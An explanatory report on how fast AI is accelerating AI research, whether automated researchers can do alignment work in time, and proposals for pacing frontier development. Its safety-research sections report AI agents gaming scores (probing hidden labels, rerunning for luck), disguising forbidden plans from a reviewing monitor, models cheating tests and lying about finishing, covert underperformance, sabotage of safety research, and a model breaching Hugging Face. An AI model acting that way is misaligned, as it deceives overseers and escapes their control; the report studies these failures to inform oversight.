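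Under its safety policy, Anthropic crosses a threshold when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, while the company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from mid-July had already passed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

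### Code, tasks and progress

Anthropic has published several other figures on how much AI contributes to its work. Most of the figures below come from its *When AI builds itself*. The supervision figure comes from its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the last row is METR's estimate.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of approved code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025 |
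| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Researchers' output with AI, by their own estimate | 4 times their output without AI in March 2026 |
| Share of research work done by AI with only high-level supervision | 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March |
| Pace of capability progress | 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 |

Only the last row measures how fast AI is improving. The share of code that AI writes could reach 100% without changing the pace of research, if researchers still had to wait for the same experiments. The amount of code can grow because AI writes longer programs, or because people ask for tools they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

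The 26% figure is more relevant because it describes work that AI does without constant direction. But it is a share of tasks, and as Narayanan objected, the tasks that people still do may determine how fast research goes.

OpenAI's September 2026 report on how AI was accelerating its research has a similar limitation. In it, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which is a milestone for the kind of task AI can do under human direction. A company could reach that milestone without its models improving much faster.

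Researchers' estimates of their own output do measure productivity, but people are bad at judging it. In an early 2025 METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff, who were also using much better models. Anthropic thinks the true figure for March was somewhat below 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a true 4x would require AI to be as useful as a change that let all technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including their thinking and meetings. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely.

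Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to work out researchers' speed from the amount of code. Suppose that researchers used to spend a fraction β of their time coding, that they now produce M times as much code, and that AI doesn't help with anything else. In a standard economic model, their total output rises by a factor of

U = M^β.

If researchers spend half their time on coding and produce eight times as much code, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. U hardly changes if coding and other work are poor substitutes for each other. In one such case, AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, because researchers would move most of their coding time to other work. With that extra time, their total output would still rise 2.75-fold.

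Padding is a bigger problem. Kwa roughly estimates from the 2025 experiment that AI's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's for the same purpose. If so, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and U falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate of U is 2.5 from coding agents alone, and AI's help with other parts of the job would raise it.

Making researchers 2.5 times as productive doesn't make research 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also need compute. Greenblatt has suggested that

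pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Under this formula, 2.5 times as much labour makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and hardware continues as before, overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code in the spring of 2026 is therefore consistent with a speed-up of about a third. METR's estimate for the autumn is much higher, so either AI's contribution rose quickly over the summer, AI was helping with much more than code, or METR attributed too much to AI.

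The remaining human contribution is mostly judgement about what to work on. Anthropic tested its models' judgement by finding 129 moments when its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asking the models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 chose better than the researcher 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This shows that the models improved, but not that they have better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. Anthropic also argues that AI can speed up progress a great deal without good judgement, because breakthroughs are rare and most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

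### From a doubled pace to superhuman researchers

Lifland and colleagues began their November forecast by separating AI's contribution from everything else. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounted for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7, so AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier gave under a 4% chance of that speedup by November 2026. The speedup also put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

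Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the investigation, considered how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace:

1. AI progress comes from training compute and from software. If each used to contribute half, and training compute still grows at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If software contributed two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.
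2. Software progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Improvements get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary boost to labour might be about 10 times.

Cotra compares a tenfold boost to a time warp in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less. Cotra's estimate is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff had reported informally. But both numbers are shaky, because self-reports tend to be too high and Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute grew no faster than before.

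The third step also implies how fast AI's boost to research must grow for the loop to sustain itself. Suppose that research effort used to double every two years, just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If software now improves three times as fast, the difficulty also grows three times as fast, and effort must double three times in two years. Hiring and new chips supply one of those doublings, so AI must supply the other two. Because labour counts for half of research effort in Cotra's model, AI's boost to labour would have to grow fourfold every year to keep progress at its new pace. If research effort used to double every year, the boost would have to grow 16-fold every year.

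Staff estimates of the boost rose from 4 in March to about 12 in November, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. That would be enough to sustain the new pace if the old doubling time was two years, but far too little if it was one year. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply that its research effort roughly tripled each year between 2022 and 2025, which suggests the one-year doubling time. However, the two staff estimates come from different surveys and may not be comparable.

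Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up of software research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
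| Extend Anthropic's figures on the automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

They also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, which puts superintelligence about a year away if software alone can cause an intelligence explosion. They all now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, with a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

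The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them rely on recent data from one company. Anthropic's figures for closely and loosely supervised work cover only months in which the loosely supervised share rose from almost nothing to a quarter, and many curves fit a rise like that. Lifland and colleagues kept only the few simulation runs that matched the new evidence. That evidence had a chance of under 4% under their model, so the model may be wrong, in which case the surviving runs are a poor guide to what comes next. The date also moved later when they required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well. However, most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late.

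### The step to superintelligence within a year

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". A rough calculation shows how a twofold speed-up could lead there. Suppose that the models of November 2026 were six years of progress short of superintelligence, at the old pace. The time needed depends on what happens to the pace:

- If the pace stays at twice the old one, six years of progress takes three years.
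- If the pace doubles after every two years' worth of progress, the three stages take 12, 6 and 3 months, or 21 months in all.
- If the pace doubles after every single year's worth, the six stages take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, and AI becomes superintelligent in just under 12 months.

The six years are only an example, but the amount of progress matters less than it seems if the pace keeps doubling. In the last case, even ten years of progress would take less than 12 months, because the later stages are so short. At a steady pace, the same progress would take five years.

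The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the pace will keep rising, which is its weakest step. METR measured a higher rate after October 2025 than before it. Two rates can show that progress sped up, but not whether it will speed up again. No runaway followed when the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in April 2024, although people were doing nearly all of the research then. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence for compounding, but Anthropic redacted the details. Once AI does all the research, the outcome will depend on r, which nobody has measured under those conditions.

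Whether the acceleration compounds also depends on what caused it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would buy more compute for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. Suppose that software is improving three times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, labour must be about seven times as productive if research compute has only followed its old trend, but only three times as productive if the company also has three times as much research compute as that trend would have given it. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

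Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Steady fourfold annual growth would help to maintain a steady pace, but Tadepalli's explanation requires research compute to have grown faster than before. Total spending doesn't show how much went on experiments. METR's cancelled check of how Anthropic divides its compute might have helped to settle this.

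If Tadepalli is right, AI still started the acceleration, since its help made the extra compute worth buying. But the next speedup would also need more chips, so the acceleration would compound more slowly than one that relies on software alone, and a limit on research compute would restrain it more.

Neither Cotra nor the AI Futures Project treats the one-year extrapolation as certain. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 65% at most. They called for a pause because they think a superhuman AI researcher built on this schedule would probably be misaligned. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause in November 2026. Waiting for clearer evidence would be risky if the pace really is doubling with each year's worth of progress. The pace would then reach four times the old rate by May 2027, and would double again by the time METR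 finished another eleven-week investigation.

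## Whether human-level AI could do the safety work in time

If AI progress kept accelerating, the interval might last only a few months. Some safety work would fit into that time. By August 2026, AI agents could find a way to reduce a known fault in a small model within two days if a computer could score the result. Much of the other work has no such score, and some of it would take years of thought or months of waiting, however many AIs a company assigned to it.

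### Learning from a weaker teacher

People who train an AI more capable than themselves will give it feedback that contains mistakes. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model stands in for the people and labels a set of examples, often wrongly. A strong model then learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to do better than its teacher, and ideally as well as if every label had been right. The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

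PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the student would get 80% after training on correct labels. If the student gets 75% after learning from the teacher, the PGR is 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The student and teacher models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, and the student was about eight times the size of the teacher. Each copy of Claude received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, then chose its own ideas, ran its own experiments and shared its findings on a forum.

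Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favoured the agents because they worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for seven days. They could also invent methods and submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked.

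The agents' methods only partly carried over to new problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, they found no significant improvement. They suspected this was because they had applied the method in a simple way.

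The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others uncovered hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified these entries.

The agents could work towards the 0.97 only because the researchers had the correct labels and scored every attempt against them. People overseeing a superintelligence wouldn't have the correct answers, so they would have to find a method on problems they could score and trust it on problems they couldn't. The mixed results on new problems therefore matter more than the 0.97.

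### Ten faults that a computer can score

The second experiment tested whether agents could fix particular kinds of bad behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten such behaviours, one at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agent then saw the model's score and tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours.

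Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also added several controls:

- A second AI read the code before each run and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.
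- Agents had to write up a method before seeing its result, so they couldn't change the explanation afterwards.
- The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.
- For each fault, they kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, has these results for the best method on each fault:

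| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
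| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Most of the figures are the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised them somewhat. The hidden benchmarks are a better test, and the leading method beat the original model there on all ten faults. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly every fault in conversations that another AI had designed to provoke it.

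The repairs made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Their controls were too weak to catch this because the check used so few questions that it could miss a drop of about 11 points.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could revise theirs many times. Chen and colleagues see this as a reason to have people choose what to measure and agents, which cost about $4 an hour, search for methods.

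Another trial came closer to what an AI company would need during the interval, because one model had to align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 developed its method using the same kind of test that produced the final score, and two points is a small lead.

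### Faults without a benchmark

Chen and colleagues replaced "reliably" in their title with "well-characterized", which describes the result better. Agents can't work on a fault that nobody has noticed, because no benchmark for it exists. Other faults may appear only after an AI has been working for days. An agent that can do hundreds of half-hour training runs could do very few tests that last for days, so alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their repairs would survive further training on other tasks.

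Someone must first decide what to measure, and Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck because agents can generate and test ideas so easily. Agents have also done badly at it. Expert reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues rejected the papers from the two open-ended projects carried out by Opus 4.8, the same model that repaired the ten faults.

Neither experiment involved a system more capable than the people in charge. The weak-to-strong study imitated that situation by having a weaker model teach a stronger one, but both models were far less capable than the researchers. The researchers could understand every method the agents found, and checking them took much less time than inventing them would have. They expect that to change if agents keep optimising for scores alone, because the agents may eventually find methods that work but that nobody can explain.

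### Three months of work

A company with human-level AI would have far more labour than these experiments used. Suppose again that it ran 30,000 copies at 30 times human speed, equivalent to 900,000 researchers. If the company assigned a tenth of the workforce to safety for three months, it would have

900,000 × 1/10 × 1/4 year = 22,500 researcher-years of labour,

but only

30 × 1/4 year = 7.5 years of consecutive thought.

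A human team of 1,000 would need more than 22 years to do as much work. But no AI could take one line of thought further than an equally able person could in 7.5 years. Assigning every AI to safety would multiply the labour by ten but would not change that limit.

Suppose solving alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 are for pieces that would each take one researcher five years. The other 100 are for four hard problems that can't be split up and would each take one researcher 25 years. The company has more than 22 times the labour it needs, and its AIs finish the five-year pieces in two months. But each hard problem takes them ten months, so after three months all four remain unsolved and about 96% of the labour has gone unused. If the company had a year instead, its AIs could do 30 years of consecutive thinking and solve all four.

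Researchers disagree about whether alignment contains problems like these. Soares thinks its theoretical core does. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* gives two of his examples: Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Einstein took about eight years from his first insight to the finished theory. At 30 times the speed, that would take a little over three months, so even work of this kind might almost fit in the time available.

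Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new safety nonprofit Resolution and previously of the UK's AI Security Institute, is more hopeful about theory. He told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2026 that theoretical work may be unusually easy to automate, because AI can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem by OpenAI's agents supports his view, at least for questions that someone has already stated precisely. In alignment, though, finding the right question may be the part that takes years.

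Experiments set a different limit, because faster thinking doesn't shorten them. In 90 days, a researcher could run about 4,300 half-hour training runs one after another, but only 45 two-day experiments or six two-week ones. A three-month training run would take up the whole period, so nobody could use its result to design the next one. More chips would let the AIs run more experiments at once, which helps them compare many options but doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

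People would also have trouble keeping up. If each researcher-year produced one paper, and a person needed a week to check it properly, checking all 22,500 papers would take about 1,700 people the full three months. Reviewers could read only the most important papers, but then they would have to trust an AI to choose them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests having AIs condense a large body of research into a few new papers. Another AI would then try to predict the original findings from these papers alone, to test whether anything important was missing.

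On this budget, the company could most plausibly finish work that divides into short pieces with clear results. It could reduce known faults, attack its own monitoring systems to find weaknesses, fix flaws in software and prove theorems that a computer can check. It would be much less likely to learn how months of further training change a model's behaviour, or to settle whether a superintelligence would be safe.

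### Convincing mistakes

All of this assumes that the AIs' research is sound. Bowkis and colleagues, who worked at the AI Security Institute, argue that even AIs with no hidden aims could lead a company to deploy a dangerous successor. Before deployment, the company needs to estimate how likely the successor is to be scheming. It can't do this by giving the model a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so it has to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much weight to give each result. Such judgments are part of what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which people are bad at supervising.

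AI could make the errors harder to find. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes a person would be unlikely to make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. An AI reviewer can help by pointing out errors for people to check, but people can't as easily check its assurance that nothing is missing.

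Even sound research can support the wrong conclusion if every result depends on the same assumption. Suppose a company starts with a 50% chance that its new model is scheming, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false theory of how models behave, and so provide no evidence about scheming, the chance falls only to about 5%, which is 50 times higher. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such an assumption.

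Models in use in 2026 already produced misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt describes similar problems with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult research tasks. The models oversold incomplete work and played down problems, and their write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers instructed to look for that kind of cheating. Runs in which a model cheated could look better than honest runs even though they achieved less.

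Greenblatt attributes this mainly to training that rewards the appearance of success, not to a plan to sabotage. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would become much rarer within a year on tasks like his own, since it annoys customers. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and nobody can check the answer quickly. Safety research has more of these tasks than capabilities research, so the problem could slow safety work more.

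Bowkis and colleagues, like Carlsmith, want researchers to test reviewers on planted errors and on questions whose answers experts already know. But reviewers could find planted errors and still miss natural ones.

### Deliberate sabotage

An AI that wanted power would have a reason to sabotage safety research. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a test for such sabotage, in which a model plays a research assistant at a leading AI company and is asked to help with safety research. In some versions, the research would change or monitor the model itself, which gives it more reason to interfere.

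*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that current models don't appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of secretly underperforming. This is reassuring about the models of 2026, but the paper also finds that auditors struggle to catch sabotage, so they might miss it in a later model.

Some of the agents that repaired the ten faults already tried to mislead their overseers to get a better score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases, an agent reran the same method, hoping for a luckier result. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals. None of the disguised plans reached the top three for its fault, so the controls worked well against this kind of cheating. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and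 the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught.

A company would also have to keep its automated researchers contained. OpenAI failed to do this in the incident that Axios reported in July in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### When AI surpasses its overseers

Even if the AIs were honest and their research was correct, their evidence would come from models no more capable than people, and the company would want to use it to build something far more capable. Irving expects a "phase shift" at that point. Companies train models to behave well and to help supervise one another, and they watch for misbehaviour. Irving thinks these methods could work, but he told Reed that "none of the data you have is on that distribution", meaning that no experiment so far has involved a superintelligence.

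Irving's example comes from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it became fairly good at this. They then trained it to write poetry, but its good behaviour didn't carry over to the new skill. It still answered questions politely, but it would readily write horribly racist poems.

Sparrow is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the model was primitive and the team could see and correct the problem. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better. He says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has believed since their time together at OpenAI that good behaviour will carry over as models grow. The results on larger models in the August experiment fit Amodei's view. But the largest models in that test were much weaker than people, who could judge whether the repairs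 had worked. Beyond human level, a model might behave well only because it knew what its overseers could detect, and their tests would give the same results as if the repairs had worked.

Moving up in small steps, as OpenAI planned in 2023, would make the change less abrupt and give a company recent evidence at every step. The trial with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 is an early example. But the company would need time to test each model before building the next, and a three-month interval allows few steps. At some point the overseers would also become unable to tell good work from bad, and they might not notice.

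Resolution hopes to study the problem before then, using mathematical models and scaled-down experiments designed to reproduce the difficulties that arise above human level. Irving doesn't necessarily expect this to produce a complete proof of safety. It might instead show that one family of training methods fails once a model surpasses its overseers, so companies would at least know what not to build.

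## Whether companies or governments could enforce a stop

An AI company that wants more time to test a model before building the next one can wait. In autumn 2026 Anthropic began doing this on a small scale. Governments could impose longer waits on every company, but they would have to check that companies and other countries complied, and have a response ready if any didn't.

### Anthropic slows down alone

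In September, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) quotes Amodei's call for "some kind of 'speed limit'" on AI that improves AI.

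Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He believes spending an extra year or two on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith gives much the same reason for slowing down in the sweet spot instead of before it.

In late November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced what Anthropic was doing:

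- It had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that someone would need to copy in order to steal it.
- It was moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance capabilities to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
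- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using that model for capabilities research.

Amodei also proposed a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days and would let an agency extend the wait. But he calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

### Why the delays gain so little time

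Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's staff and their AI agents can keep improving existing models and looking for better methods to use in January. The estimate covers only timing, so the delay could be worth more than two or three days if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

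A waiting period gains more time because it applies to every new model. Lifland expects that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, he expects delays of about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Both delays are limited because research continues with the last model to finish its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one.

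The table illustrates this with the earlier example, in which progress starts at twice the old pace and the pace doubles with each year's worth of progress. It compares how long each of the six years' worth takes with and without a two-month wait.

| Year's worth of progress | No wait | Two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 3 months | 4 months |
| Third | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
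| Fourth | 0.75 months | 1.5 months |
| Fifth | 0.4 months | 1 month |
| Sixth | 0.2 months | 0.75 months |
| Total | 11.8 months | 15.8 months |

In the second row, researchers have to use the older model for two months, during which they make four months' worth of progress. They then make the other eight months' worth in two months at the higher pace. The total delay is about four months, close to Gould and Bostock's figure. A 14-day wait in the same example adds about five weeks. The wait has the largest relative effect at the end, when the AI is most dangerous and people most need the time. The last year's worth of progress takes four times as long as it otherwise would.

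None of these measures would provide the year or two that Amodei wanted. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that slowing only to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison.

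### How soon rivals could follow

Amodei's defence is that Anthropic's competitors are close behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The lag between closed models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download, is another measure of how long one company's restraint could matter. Chan and colleagues cite a finding by Epoch AI in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. That lag suggests that if a company trained the first autonomous AI researcher and then stopped, anyone with enough chips could be running a similar model about four months later. Closed competitors would probably get there sooner.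 Stopping would keep the company's own systems from becoming more dangerous, but the company could no longer prevent others from building something stronger.

Trailing AI companies learn partly by training on the leaders' outputs and copying their methods, so if the leaders stopped, catching up might take longer than the current lag. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) estimates that American models are 4 to 8 months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if all American development halted. A halt at only one company would slow competitors less, since they could still copy from the others.

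Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a voluntary delay is real. A commenter on the announcement asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake delay, since Amodei had made the promise so publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

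Many AI researchers agree that companies can't solve this alone. More than 1,300 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that attributes the problem to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and to a lack of tools for slowing everyone together.

### Capping intelligence

In October 2026, several speakers at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, suggested limiting how intelligent future systems could become. Newton, who was there but couldn't name them under the conference's rules, writes that a strict limit could amount to a ban on superhuman AI. The speakers gave few details, so Newton lists some forms that a cap might take:

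- a speed limit on AI that improves AI
- rules against using the most capable models for AI research
- limits on how much compute a system can use, or on how many copies of itself it can run
- a ban on deploying models above some level of capability

A ban on deployment that covered only products would do little about an intelligence explosion, because a company could keep a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. A cap on capability would also require measuring whether a model has reached human level, which is difficult and which the other limits don't require.

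Newton adds that nobody yet has the power to enforce such limits. No single company or country could impose them on the rest, and the US government opposed them. AI leaders had just signed an accord with the president, but it was only "morally binding".

Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describe measures governments could prepare. A government could let a company continue only if it monitored its automated research properly, or could limit how far capabilities rose in a given period. It could require companies to run automated researchers on networks with no outside connection. It could arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular AI research jobs in an emergency. Countries could agree to warn one another of incidents, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games, and make clear how they would deter another country from starting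 one. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favoured.

### Rules for every American company

*How to pace the US frontier* turns some of these ideas into rules that the US government could impose on its own companies:

1. Pause. Companies would use all their compute to serve customers with existing models, leaving none for training.
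2. Divide the compute. Companies would use at least 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities.
3. Make AI researchers older. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
4. Limit the risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum.

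Safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, so the second rule includes a requirement that companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. If a company secretly used that compute to improve capabilities, it would fund all the work and its competitors would share the benefit. But a company might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

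In August, the AI Futures Project thought the fourth rule would be best if governments could carry it out well, because it would reward companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. In its example with three leading companies, the limit would average about 1% per company per month, and the total chance of an irreversible AI takeover would still be around 40%, compared with 75% at full speed. For comparison, American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

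Estimates of this kind depend on judgement, so companies could press the assessors for lower ones, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Lifland now considers a cap on research compute more promising than Amodei's preferred approach of blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining a compute cap with a rule against using the newest models for research. The cap would slow progress immediately, while the rule would have more effect later, once AI did most of the work.

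Such rules could probably gain about a year before China caught up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can risk slowing down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over research, the number of researchers a country has depends increasingly on its compute, so the United States could speed up again if it had to. But that would end the slowdown. Amodei seems to think domestic rules and safety work could make the risks very small, whereas Lifland thinks that would take many years, which would require an agreement with China.

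### Checking compliance

Within one country, auditors could do much of the checking by working inside the companies. Larsen and Dean propose audited disclosures, in which a company would keep a database of everything its chips do, including who ran each job, which model and data it used, and how many chip-hours it took. They concede that the basic version wouldn't stop a company with a strong reason to cheat, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further checks.

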